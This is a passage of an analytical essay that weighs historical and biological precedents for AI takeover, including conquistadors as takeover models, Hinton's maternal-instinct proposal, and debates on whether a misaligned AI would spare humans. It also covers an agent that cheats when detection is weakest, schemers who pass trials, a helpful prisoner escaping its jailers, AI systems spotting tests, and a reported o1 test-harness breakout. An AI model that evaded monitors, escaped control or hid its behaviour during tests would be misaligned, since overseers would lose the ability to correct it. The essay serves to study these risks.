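Africa kept many more of its large animals. One explanation is that they evolved alongside human ancestors and had time to adapt as the hunters became more skilful. If that is correct, the damage elsewhere depended on how suddenly people arrived as well as on how clever they were. That would be a reason to prefer slow progress in AI, though humans would have only years or decades to adapt, compared with the hundreds of thousands of years that Africa's animals had.

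### A slope or a threshold

No other animal has gained this kind of power from its intelligence. AI Impacts observes that elephants do not dominate moths. Chimpanzees are among the most intelligent animals but are endangered, while baboons live across much of Africa. Among millions of species, only humans have much control over the others. If power grew steadily with intelligence, each species should have some control over the less intelligent ones.

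This looks more like a threshold. Extra intelligence may bring little power until a species can accumulate culture, and a great deal after that. An optimist could say that humans have already crossed it, so machines would differ from them only in degree, which may be manageable. A pessimist could say that another threshold might lie ahead, and that people can no more foresee it than chimpanzees could have foreseen writing. One crossing is not enough evidence to tell which of them is right.

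Neanderthals are the best natural test of how humans fare against a species closer to them in intelligence. Their brains were about as large as those of modern humans, and they made stone tools, used fire and hunted large animals. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe.

Researchers disagree about why Neanderthals disappeared. Modern humans may have been better at hunting, or lived in larger networks that shared more. But Neanderthals lived in small, scattered and often inbred groups, so a few decades of bad climate or a new disease could have wiped them out. Some Neanderthals also had children with modern humans, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA. Earlier groups of modern humans had reached the Middle East tens of thousands of years before, and Neanderthals were living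 there after those groups had gone.

The extinction of the Neanderthals is weak evidence for or against the importance of intelligence until archaeologists know more about what caused it. If the main cause was competition with modern humans, a small advantage was enough to end a species nearly as intelligent as ours. If they died out because of small numbers and bad luck, intelligence had almost nothing to do with it.

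### Conquest between equals

In wars between human societies, neither side has greater native intelligence. In 1519 Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico with 600 men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. He faced the Mexica, or Aztecs, who ruled millions of people and had advanced mathematics, astronomy and engineering. Two years later he held their capital, Tenochtitlán. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men.

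The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used these conquests in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) to argue against a view he had heard from other researchers. They had said that an AI would need more power than everyone else combined to take over the world, and that it was unlikely to get so far ahead before others caught up. Kokotajlo replied that the Spaniards had started with a tiny fraction of their opponents' strength, and that a modest advantage in technology and experience had let them win control of much larger forces one step at a time. He also called them treacherous. Cortés entered Tenochtitlán as a guest and then took its ruler, Montezuma, hostage.

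Disease and local allies, as well as weapons, helped the Spaniards conquer Mexico. In June 1520 the Mexica drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlán and killed hundreds of his men, who had steel swords, guns and horses. When he besieged the city the next year, he had reinforcements, a small fleet built for the lake, and a far larger army of local allies, chiefly from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Mexica rule. These allies outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. Smallpox, which the Spaniards had brought with them, had also killed thousands of the defenders. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives disease as much weight as military resources and strategy. Pizarro likewise arrived just after a civil war between two Inca brothers, which had followed an epidemic that probably killed their father.

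Kokotajlo answered the point about disease with his third example, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the same period, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Disease did not help the Portuguese in this way there. But Albuquerque took harbours that ships could attack and resupply, and he did not conquer India or Persia. One critic replied that successful military campaigns are common, so Albuquerque's victories are weak evidence about a takeover.

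Kokotajlo's three examples also leave out the failures, which we would need to count to know how often a small, advanced force defeats a large society. People remember Cortés because he won. In 1528 another Spanish captain, Pánfilo de Narváez, marched inland from the coast of Florida with about 300 men and much the same weapons, and only four members of the expedition ever reached Mexico.

He wrote that he was no historian, and that even if his argument was right, "it doesn't prove anything about AI". In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and had not changed his overall opinion.

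The conquests refute the claim that a party must begin stronger than all its rivals combined to defeat them. But they are not evidence that greater intelligence produces that kind of victory, because the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. Their advantages were guns, ships, immunity to disease, and information. Pizarro knew how Cortés had won, for example, while the Inca emperor had probably never heard of Cortés. A machine could have similar advantages over people without being a superintelligence.

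Cortés's local allies may be the most useful part of the comparison. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join him against an enemy they knew, but after the war Spain claimed authority over them too. A company or government that gave an AI system more power to beat a rival would be taking a similar risk, though it could at least inspect and train the AI beforehand, which the Tlaxcalans could not do with Cortés.

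### One case and many causes

Our ancestors developed intelligence alongside hands that could make things, language, the use of fire, long childhoods and large cooperative groups. Because all of these occurred together in the lineage that now dominates the planet, each is a plausible cause of that dominance. To separate their effects, an experimenter would want a second Earth where an equally intelligent species had no hands or lived solitary lives.

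The animals that come closest to humans have only some of the traits that let humans dominate. Dolphins have large brains, live in groups and learn from each other, but they have no hands and cannot light a fire underwater, and they have never controlled much. An AI system without access to the outside world is similarly limited, but unlike a dolphin, it can get what it lacks in an afternoon if people grant it access.

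Humans show that a species with better abilities can come to decide the future of other species, and can destroy many of them without meaning to. But one case isn't enough to estimate how likely that outcome is, so human dominance over gorillas doesn't imply that the smarter party wins nine times out of ten.

No known species has designed the one that overtook it. The closest precedent is breeding. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tamer animals and getting rid of the ones that bit, which shows that a maker can shape what another creature wants. But the breeders were always more intelligent than the animals, and the wolves did not know they were being tested.

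## When the less intelligent party is in charge

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas that people have only one model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He thinks technology companies are wrong to plan on keeping AI submissive, because much smarter systems would get around any restraint and could control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He wants engineers to build "maternal instincts" into AI so that it still cares about people once it is far more capable than they are. Egan reported in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton was unsure how to do this technically but called it "the only good outcome".

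Contrary to his claim, there is more than one such case. If there were only one, history would give little support to the hope that people could control a superintelligence. The cases work in different ways, so some are better precedents than others.

### Does a baby control its mother?

Hinton had already used the example on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, when he said that evolution had worked hard to let a baby control its mother, according to Okezone's *Ilmuwan Penerima Nobel Beri Peringatan* (2024). A year later he gave a fuller account to Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He limited the claim to controllers that are *much* less intelligent, which excludes an ordinary boss with cleverer staff. He said that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, that hormones reward her for being kind to it, and that she genuinely cares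 about it. An AI with similar instincts could rewrite its code to remove them, but he thinks it would not want to. He argued that most mothers would refuse an offer to stop being bothered by crying, because they know the baby would suffer. If one AI mother turned against people, he said, only other AI mothers could restrain it.

He kept to the proposal in 2026, calling it "the best I can do here, so far" in Toronto (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*). In August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems, he said that people would not keep control by "just outthinking them" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). At a science festival in Tenerife in October, he warned of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests. He meant that AI systems might recognise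 a test and change their behaviour to pass it (Magdaleno, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*). The warning also applies to his own proposal, because an AI could act like a loving mother whenever it recognised a test. *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (International Business Times UK, 2026) noted that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligence put human safety first.

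The example also shows less control than Hinton suggests. A crying baby will probably get fed, but it cannot stop its mother from moving to another country or having it vaccinated. It can influence her only because she cares, and only as far as she thinks its wishes are good for it. Hinton is describing how a stronger party might treat a weaker one that has lost control.

Several of Hinton's critics object to that. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of his, replied at the same conference that people should never give up their dignity, and called for AI that preserves "human agency". Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, quotes Hinton's remark that "you can't fire your mother" and argues for governance and accountability instead. She also finds the image sexist, because it treats care and self-sacrifice as a woman's job. That is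 a good reason to choose another metaphor, but an engineer could still try to build the same disposition.

### What evolution had to work with

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea, "objective-driven AI", in which systems can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, the guardrails would include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules such as not running people over. LeCun regards them as the machine equivalent of instincts. He added that parental instincts often lead people and other animals to look after helpless creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat.

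Hinton's and LeCun's proposals differ more than LeCun implies. A subservient machine obeys an order even if it thinks the order is bad for people, whereas a mother often refuses a demand that she thinks is bad for her child. Hinton also expects subservience to fail. LeCun's low-level rules are the most practical part of his reply, because engineers can test whether a robot avoids people, but nobody has an equally clear test for empathy.

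Both men appeal to evolution, but evolution had a reason to make mothers care. A child can pass on its parents' genes, as National Geographic's *My Darwinian Daughters* explains. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when a gene for helping relatives will spread. A child has a one-half chance of inheriting any particular gene from its mother, so a gene that makes her sacrifice for the child spreads when:

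½ × benefit to the child > cost to the mother

The gain and the loss are both measured in expected offspring. Suppose nursing a baby through a famine gives the baby two more expected offspring and reduces the mother's by 0.5. A gene for nursing gains 1, because the baby has a half chance of carrying it, and loses 0.5, so it spreads. Babies also evolved some power over their mothers. The human placenta gives the fetus far more control over its mother than any other primate's does, according to Sapiens, and regulates the flow of nutrients in the fetus's favour.

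An AI shares no genes with its users, and nothing in its training corresponds to this inequality. Companies select for systems that customers like, but a system can please people without caring what happens to them. Evolution could also continue after failures. When a mother neglected her young, her own line might end, but the species survived. If the first superintelligence neglected people, they might not get a second attempt. Even after all that selection, a mother's care still depends on her circumstances, and a hamster under stress may eat part of her litter.

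Futurism's *Mommy Issues* asked whether "maternal instinct" exists even in humans, and Boran repeats the philosopher Paul Thagard's point that human care depends on a chemistry and physiology that computers lack. Hinton mentioned social pressure as well as instinct. If a mother's care depends partly on pressure from neighbours, relatives and the law, it depends on people about as capable as she is, and a superintelligence might have no such peers.

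### A first attempt in a toy world

When an interviewer asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his idea had begun, he answered, "Not really." *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes this answer and describes an early attempt. In the simulation, a "mother" network trains a "child" network that earns rewards for its own task, while simulated people sometimes ask for water. Each request expires after two steps, and the water may be poisoned. If the child has poisoned water and two steps left, it must replace the water immediately to serve the person safely on the next step.

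Balogh first proves that if neither a learner's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the other person, the learner will behave the same way whatever counts as harm. Care therefore has to come from outside the learner's objective. For the learner, here a child, Balogh adds a separate measure of which actions are acceptable, which the child's own rewards cannot alter. This measure is used to rule out harmful actions before the child chooses.

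If the child loses 50 points for neglecting a thirsty person, it will still neglect her whenever its own task earns over 50 points more than helping. A veto prevents this by removing neglect from the child's options, however large the reward. In one experiment, with the mother gone and these protections in place, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

Balogh's mechanism is closer to LeCun's guardrails than to Hinton's instincts. Hinton's argument relies on the child choosing to keep the mechanism, but Balogh has no general result on whether it would, and he did not test a child more capable than its mother. His simulation shows that engineers can protect a concern for others from a competing reward when they have defined harm in advance. It provides little evidence about a machine that can alter those protections.

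A larger capability gap would weaken the baby's only means of expressing itself, even if it did not weaken real care. In the nineteenth century, many parents gave crying babies Mrs Winslow's Soothing Syrup, which contained morphine. Most of those parents presumably loved their children, but the syrup stopped the crying without removing its cause, and it killed some of the babies. An AI trained to reduce human complaints could likewise suppress them without addressing their causes, using far more effective methods.

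### Cats and worms

Cats satisfy Hinton's condition that the controller be much less intelligent. In 2009 Karen McComb of the University of Sussex and her colleagues found that cats asking for food mix a cry into their purr, at roughly the pitch of a baby's cry. Listeners judged these purrs more urgent and less pleasant than ordinary ones, even if they had never owned a cat. Cats benefit from a reaction humans evolved for their own young.

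Guinea worms do something similar with hardly any brain. The worm grows inside a person for about a year and comes out through a burning blister, usually on the leg. When the person cools the leg in a pond, the worm releases its larvae into the water, and other people can become infected by drinking it.

Guinea worms and cats both exploit a human weakness that people have not removed. People who understand the weakness can often work around it. In the mid-1980s, about 3.5 million people a year caught guinea worm. Health workers then taught villagers to filter their water and keep infected people out of ponds, and in recent years there have been fewer than 20 human cases annually, without any vaccine. Cats have done better because people like them, but they rarely influence more than meals and doors, and their owners still decide whether they have kittens.

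People might discover a weakness in a superintelligence too, such as an input that reliably makes it stop. They could rely on it only as long as the machine did not find the weakness, or found it but did not try to repair it. A larger gap in intelligence makes either condition less likely to last, so this is one of the least reliable ways to control a superintelligence.

### Shaping by a slow process

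Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it shaped the desires of every person. For most of history, wanting sex was enough to produce children, so genes could spread without people caring about them. Then people invented reliable contraception. According to the United Nations, women in more than half of all countries now average fewer than 2.1 children, the number that would keep the population steady.

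Genes may eventually adapt to contraception. Suppose a heritable wish for large families gives its carriers 20% more surviving children than other people, and all of those children inherit it. The ratio of carriers to everyone else then grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. Carriers would increase from 1% of the population to half of it in about 25 generations (1.2²⁵ is about 95). That is more than 600 years, whereas contraception spread around the world in a few decades.

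Dog breeding has had more lasting success. Most dogs still want human company thousands of years after people began breeding them. But dogs have never been able to redesign their own breeds, and breeders could keep correcting their work.

AI training is much faster than breeding or natural selection, but it could fail in the same way. Training may give a system a goal that matches the intended one only while the system's options are limited, much as the human sex drive led to children before contraception. If the system later gains new options, its developers have to notice that the goals differ and correct it before it can resist. The more intelligent it is relative to them, the less time they have. Developers could still control a superintelligence indirectly if they instilled the right goals before it became more intelligent than they are.

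### Pay, law and force

A hospital's owner may know nothing about surgery and can still dismiss a surgeon. An elected government commands an army that could overthrow it. In these cases the party with less skill or strength has another means of control, such as money, legal authority or the loyalty of other armed people. These cases don't meet Hinton's condition of a large gap in intelligence, since ministers, for example, are not much less intelligent than generals, but people who design institutions know them best.

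The party in charge can lose control even to people of equal intelligence. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected the Roman emperor, murdered Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded.

When civilian control of the military works, it is usually because no general can act alone. A general planning a coup needs officers, drivers and radio operators to obey him, and each of them has to consider what will happen if it fails. A company's owner relies on auditors and courts that understand the business about as well as its managers do. A superintelligence with access to enough computers could run copies of itself instead of recruiting thousands of accomplices who might waver, and no human auditor would be its equal.

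A superintelligence would still need electricity, so people would have leverage over it as long as they controlled its power supply. But its greater intelligence would make it better at persuading them to give up that control, finding another supplier, or choosing a moment to act when nobody was watching.

### What deters a cleverer agent

Economists study such arrangements as relations between a *principal*, who delegates a task, and an *agent*, who carries it out and usually knows more about it. Suppose an agent gains 100 by cheating and loses 1,000 if the principal catches it. If p is the chance of detection and the agent keeps the gain either way, the average value of cheating is:

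100 − 1,000p

This is negative when p is above 10%, so the principal can miss nearly nine cheats in ten and still make honesty the better choice. If a caught agent also has to return the 100, the threshold falls slightly, to 100/1,100, or about 9.1%. A less intelligent principal therefore does not need to check everything if the penalty is large and always follows detection.

The threshold moves quickly if the agent has more to gain or less to lose:

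| Gain from cheating | Loss if the principal catches the agent | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | Above 10% |
| 500 | 1,000 | Above 50% |
| 100 | 200 | Above 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | No rate is enough |

A more capable agent can affect every part of this calculation. It can hide its cheating better, which lowers the chance of detection. It may find more valuable ways to cheat, and it may be able to escape the penalty. If it succeeded in taking control of the future, its gain would outweigh any penalty people could impose, and they could no longer impose one.

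The agent can also choose when to cheat. Suppose a company detects 50% of cheating on weekdays but only 2% at weekends. Its average over the week is about 36%, which looks more than sufficient to deter cheating. But an agent that knows the schedule cheats only at weekends, when cheating is worth 100 − 20, or 80.

False accusations also weaken deterrence, because an agent that may be punished anyway has less reason to be honest. If the principal wrongly punishes honest work with probability f, an honest agent loses 1,000f on average. Deterrence then requires p − f, not just p, to exceed 10%. An observer who flags 20% of a strong player's bad moves and 10% of the good ones would be exactly at this limit, so the agent would do equally well whether it cheated or not.

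All this assumes that the agent has something to lose. A fine or a prison sentence would not deter a program. Retraining or shutdown could be a loss to a system with long-term goals, but a system that expects its developers to replace it next month anyway would lose little by being caught.

### Several checks that depend on one ability

Democracies have long delegated decisions to experts whom most voters can't second-guess. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines what makes this possible and asks what would happen if the expert were a superintelligence with legal authority over a limited field.

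Central banks are his main example of accountability. They publish minutes, their leaders testify to legislators, and politicians choose who replaces those leaders. A legislator can see whether inflation is close to the target without understanding the bank's models, and staff economists can help her judge the testimony. If the minutes are uninformative, the hearings and appointments still hold the bank accountable.

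Rost looks to the Roman dictators for an example of correction. The Senate gave them full authority for up to six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost attributes the system's success to the dictator's limited advantage over other Romans, his community's expectations, and the consequences he would have faced for staying on. Rost considers the European Commission as an example of contestation, the power of the governed to challenge a decision. Member states, the European Parliament and the courts can all oppose the Commission, though many scholars think voters have too little say.

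While the gap in intelligence is moderate, these arrangements fail in different ways, so one can make up for another's failure. A much larger gap would weaken several at once. People who could not follow a superintelligence's reasons could not judge its explanations, tell whether it deserved a penalty, or know which decisions to challenge. Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and contestation would then decline together, because all three depend on people's ability to evaluate the agent independently.

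If three independent checks each miss one serious abuse in ten, all three will miss the same abuse only one time in 1,000. But if they all rely on the same team's understanding, an abuse that fools the team gets past every check, and together they could miss as many as one in ten.

Rost treats correction as a separate problem, because a superintelligence would have to accept limits that it could overcome. It might accept them because it shared people's values, because its design left no way around the limits, or because it concluded that keeping human trust was worthwhile. But somebody would still have to decide when correction was necessary. Rost's account of Rome supports this, since he says that each condition that kept dictators in check depended on other people's ability to monitor, judge and punish them.

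Part of this conclusion is true by definition, because Rost calls a gap "radical" when the overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to keep these checks working. He does not estimate how large the gap would have to be, or how long better tools could postpone that point. He considers only a single superintelligence, though he suggests that several with different goals might check one another. He also suggests confining such a system to fields where people can judge the results, as they do with inflation.

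His most practical warning is that when the system succeeds in one field, a legislature has good reason to give it another. Each vote may be democratic and sensible, but enough of them will remove those limits without the machine breaking a rule.

### The heir and the kindergartners

Writers on AI have also invented cases in which the less intelligent party is formally in charge. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, described one in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). An eight-year-old inherits a company worth a trillion dollars and must hire an adult to run it and manage her life. She can't see references or CVs, so she has to choose through an interview or work trial she designs herself. Cotra divides the applicants into saints, who want to help her; sycophants, who will do whatever pleases her in the short term; and schemers, who want her fortune for their own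 purposes.

A clever sycophant or schemer can do everything in the trial that a saint would do. If 10 of 100 applicants are saints and all 100 pass, her chance of hiring a saint is still 10%. A harder trial won't help unless it includes something that saints do and the others can't or won't imitate.

The child in this case has no competent adult on her side, whereas real child heirs have trustees and courts, which supply the independent judgement that Rost considers essential. The applicants also arrive with their motives already formed. AI developers can influence a system's motives, run the trial thousands of times and examine the network, none of which the child could do. But Cotra's point still holds wherever those methods amount to rewarding good answers, because training would reward sycophants as much as saints.

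In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a prisoner who wants to help the captors. A disease has killed everyone over the age of five except one adult, and a group of kindergartners has locked this adult in a cell and asked for help making humanity flourish. They won't let the adult out to show them how to plant food, and they are afraid to bring tools near the cell. The adult has to teach them to read before written instructions are any use. Tegmark expects the adult to try to break out, since this would be better for the children too.

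The adult's good intentions don't keep the children in control. This supports the lesson of the off-switch game that a helpful machine may override people who judge badly. But Tegmark assumes that the adult gives little weight to the children's right to decide. An adult who cared about that right might stay in the cell and accept slower progress, at least while nobody was starving. Tegmark also makes the jailers so incompetent that most readers will want the prisoner to escape. Fewer would want this if the jailers were capable teenagers, so the case is more informative about an extreme gap in ability than a moderate one.

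### The owl and the off switch

Bostrom begins *Superintelligence* with an unfinished fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl to help build their nests and watch for the neighbourhood cat. One suggests that they learn to tame owls first. The others reply that finding an owl egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. The few who stay behind soon find that taming is hard to study without an owl to practise on.

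By choosing an owl, Bostrom assumes that the helper will be dangerous unless somebody tames it, since owls eat small birds. Hinton does much the same when he compares AI to a "cute tiger cub" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Neither comparison is evidence that AI will be dangerous. The fable is more useful for its point that the sparrows should learn to tame an owl before they raise one. AI researchers now have something like a young owl to practise on, which Bostrom's sparrows lacked. But what they learn will help only if the same methods work on the adult, and a young owl may be tame only because it is too weak to hurt anyone.

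Bostrom replied to people who trust in an off switch that chimpanzees never switched humanity off, because humans foresee threats and plan around them. That is partly right, but chimpanzees also lacked advantages that people have over today's AI. No chimpanzee could have known what early humans would become, whereas many people are already discussing the danger from AI. Today's AI also depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, while humans never depended on chimpanzees for food or shelter.

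Chimpanzees are therefore a better guide to a later stage, when machines no longer need people and people may need the machines. Hinton told Zhao that a kill switch would fail even if an AI could do nothing but talk. The AI would tell the person guarding the switch that shutting it down would stop the electricity and leave the world to starve. That warning would be true if people had by then put the AI in charge of the power grid and the food supply.

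## How the stronger treat the weaker

If machines no longer needed people and people could not stop them, the future would depend on how the machines chose to treat people. Humans already have that kind of power over many other species, and their record, which includes both factory farms and nature reserves, is the closest evidence available.

### Billions of chickens and a billion dogs

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, most of them chickens, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. That is almost 11 animals for every person alive, or about 240 million a day. The total rose by 1.85% in a year, more than twice as fast as the human population. It leaves out fish, which the UN measures by weight, and, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat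 every year*, the male chicks that egg producers kill because they will never lay. Egg producers in the European Union alone kill about 330 million of these chicks a year.

Humans make up 36% of the world's mammals by weight, their livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals, from mice to whales, the remaining 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The wild share is uncertain because researchers have global counts for only about 6% of land species, but no plausible correction would bring it near 10%. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their animals combined. People and their animals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals now weigh about 60 million, according to the Weizmann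 Institute, where Greenspoon works.

People also look after animals. The world has up to a billion dogs and about 600 million cats, though these include strays. Protected areas covered 17.36% of the land and 9.81% of the sea in August 2026, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas*. The conservation body IUCN warns that there is too little data to tell how well the protection works.

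Animal welfare law varies just as widely. Global Animal Law's *ANIMAL LEGISLATIONS IN THE WORLD AT NATIONAL LEVEL* groups countries, from those where its researchers found no animal welfare law to those whose constitutions give the state a duty towards animals. Some civil codes now recognise that animals can feel, or no longer class them as things, but people can still own them. World Animal Protection considers Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act, passed in 2022, late but of high quality.

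A leaked European plan suggests that even a low-cost improvement in how people treat hens may take until 2040. In 2025 about 135 million hens in the EU, just over a third of the flock, lived in cages. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* reports that the plan would give farmers 12 years to give up cages and most hatcheries five years to stop killing male chicks. The European Commission estimates that the reforms would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg. Farmers need time to pay for new buildings, and the plan may change before the Commission formally proposes it.

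### Why pigs and dogs live differently

Pigs can learn to move a cursor with a joystick, so low intelligence can't explain why people eat pigs but keep dogs as pets. The same rabbit could be a pet, food, a laboratory animal or, in Australia, a pest. How people treat an animal depends more on what they want from it, and what they would have to give up to leave it alone, than on how intelligent it is.

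Humans keep useful animals in large numbers, but that doesn't make the animals' lives good. Cattle are 38% of the world's mammals by weight. Chickens raised for meat usually live for about six weeks, and breeders have made them grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Owners give food and medicine to the animals they love, but they also decide how those animals live and breed. For example, people who liked flat faces bred pugs that struggle to breathe.

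Competition for space is often worst for animals that people neither use nor dislike. When a farmer drains a marsh, frogs lose their habitat even though the farmer has nothing against them. Moral concern can protect animals that are of no use to anyone, but it does so most easily when people have little to lose. Most countries gave up commercial whaling in the 1980s, long after petroleum had replaced whale oil in lamps. Marine mammals have recovered a little in recent decades, though Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that their total mass is still about 70% lower than in the 1850s.

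A superintelligence's reasons for sparing people could likewise change. People would be useful to a machine that still needed them to run its power stations, and could be in the way of one that had built its own. Writers on AI have made at least five different predictions about what would happen then.

### A machine with no interest in people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the bleakest prediction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training gives AI systems strange preferences that nobody chose, and that keeping people happy and free would hardly ever be the best way to satisfy those preferences. In their view, even a machine that did not hate people would have little reason to keep them, because it could build better workers and, if it wanted pets, could probably design ones it liked more.

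Soares had explained the reasoning in an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?* Living things contain energy that a machine could use, and it could burn them while also collecting sunlight. Even if it left life on Earth alone, the planet would freeze once the machine had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. People who had built one superintelligence could also build another, which might be a serious rival, and killing those people could be easier than watching them forever.

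According to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026), Max Tegmark said in an interview that people keep horses because they find them useful or like them, but destroy ants that get in the way. In his scenario, robots decide to cover California with data centres. When residents try to stop them from demolishing houses, the robots treat the residents as obstacles and justify their response as self-defence.

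Some optimists reply that the Solar System is so large that a superintelligence would have no reason to bother with Earth. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, worked out what leaving Earth its light would cost. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with radius R, about 6,400 km. At Earth's distance d, about 150 million km, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore:

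πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is less than half a billionth. The same share of $170 billion, Yudkowsky's figure for the fortune of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Arnault would never miss $77, but he won't send it to a stranger unless he wants to, and being rich doesn't make him want to.

The loss of sunlight could be greater because Earth moves. If the collectors stayed fixed, they would have to leave a ring open along Earth's whole orbit, losing about one part in 23,000 of the Sun's light (R/d, Earth's radius divided by its distance from the Sun). Collectors that turned aside as Earth passed would avoid nearly all of that loss.

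Yudkowsky argues that companies would not stop at building an easygoing machine, one that might not want all the sunlight. In his example, if OpenAI made an AI that went off to live in the woods with a single solar panel, it would call that AI a failure and build another. Companies want systems that can solve hard problems, and he thinks training for hard problems produces persistence. In one test, OpenAI asked an early version of its o1 model to break into a program. The program had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found a way into the system that ran the test programs, started a new copy of the program and made it print the secret answer.

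That is good evidence of persistence within a task, but not of unlimited appetite, since the model needed nothing more once it had the answer. Yudkowsky also claims that a mind with a hundred haphazard wants would probably have at least one that more energy could always satisfy a little better. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is true of the systems companies train.

The Arnault comparison refutes the argument from the size of the Solar System, but it leaves open whether a superintelligence would have some wish to spare people. Even a faint wish could be enough, because sparing them would take so few resources. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually have by well under a billionth. One commenter on Soares's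 post thought guarding people would also take little, since even several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the people themselves.

### A trillionth of the universe

In a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano objected that Soares had skipped the most important question, whether an AI would care about people even slightly. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's annual income is about $100. Human societies spend far more than that on wild animals, and even on respecting gods that most of their members don't believe in.

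He developed the argument in a longer exchange with Soares in 2023. By "kindness" he meant using a small share of one's resources to help whatever weaker beings exist get what they want. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we can observe, and he estimated that they devote well over a millionth of their resources to this. He thought it strange to be confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. Humans were not selected for kindness to frogs, and using so few resources on it is hardly a disadvantage, so neither selection nor training would do much to remove it.

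Christiano also thought that a messy mind was more likely to include some kindness. Suppose an AI has 1,000 separate desires, and each independently has a one-in-200 chance of including some concern for weaker beings. The chance that at least one does is over 99% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). But desires from the same training are not independent. If they were all alike in this respect, the chance would still be one in 200. The same arithmetic makes it likely that some desire is bad for people, such as a desire to turn Earth into a data centre. Christiano accepted that small preferences could count against people as well as for them.

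Yudkowsky argued that human kindness depended on many accidents of history, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand other people, and that a machine would be very unlikely to repeat them all. Christiano replied that if many separate causes each made humans a little kinder, other minds would probably have some causes of their own. For example, AI systems learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and developers reward them for seeming kind. He conceded that kindness would probably disappear if training kept penalising it as the system became more intelligent.

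Soares did not deny that an AI might care about people in some way. His main reply was that most ways of caring about a weaker being's wishes would not give people a life they would value. An AI might grant every wish at once, including wishes that would ruin the person who made them. Or it might alter humanity to suit its own taste and preserve the result. He doubted that humans would do much better if they met a young alien species, because they would probably try to teach the aliens about friendship instead of giving them what they wanted.

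Christiano thought this made ordinary consideration seem much harder than it is. Someone who wants to help another creature usually tries something else after learning that it hates the proposed help. He thought an AI could respect people's autonomy without a complete theory of what they would want after long reflection. By the end, Soares had moved somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI might keep people and reshape them instead of killing them.

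Human behaviour gives both Christiano and Soares some support. People who protect wetlands mostly want the birds to go on living as birds, which fits Christiano's view. Pugs are closer to what Soares fears, since the people who bred them into their current shape were fond of them. Both men would prefer that nobody test which view is right, since even Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

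Much of Christiano's fear comes from situations where slight kindness would make no difference. Several AIs might fight one another, and one that paused to keep Earth habitable could lose. An AI that was not yet very powerful might kill people because it could not otherwise be sure of beating them. Human history supports this worry. The hunters who wiped out New Zealand's moas were presumably as capable of kindness as people today, but they were hungry. Large nature reserves came much later, in societies wealthy enough to maintain them.

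### Trade, and what became of the horse

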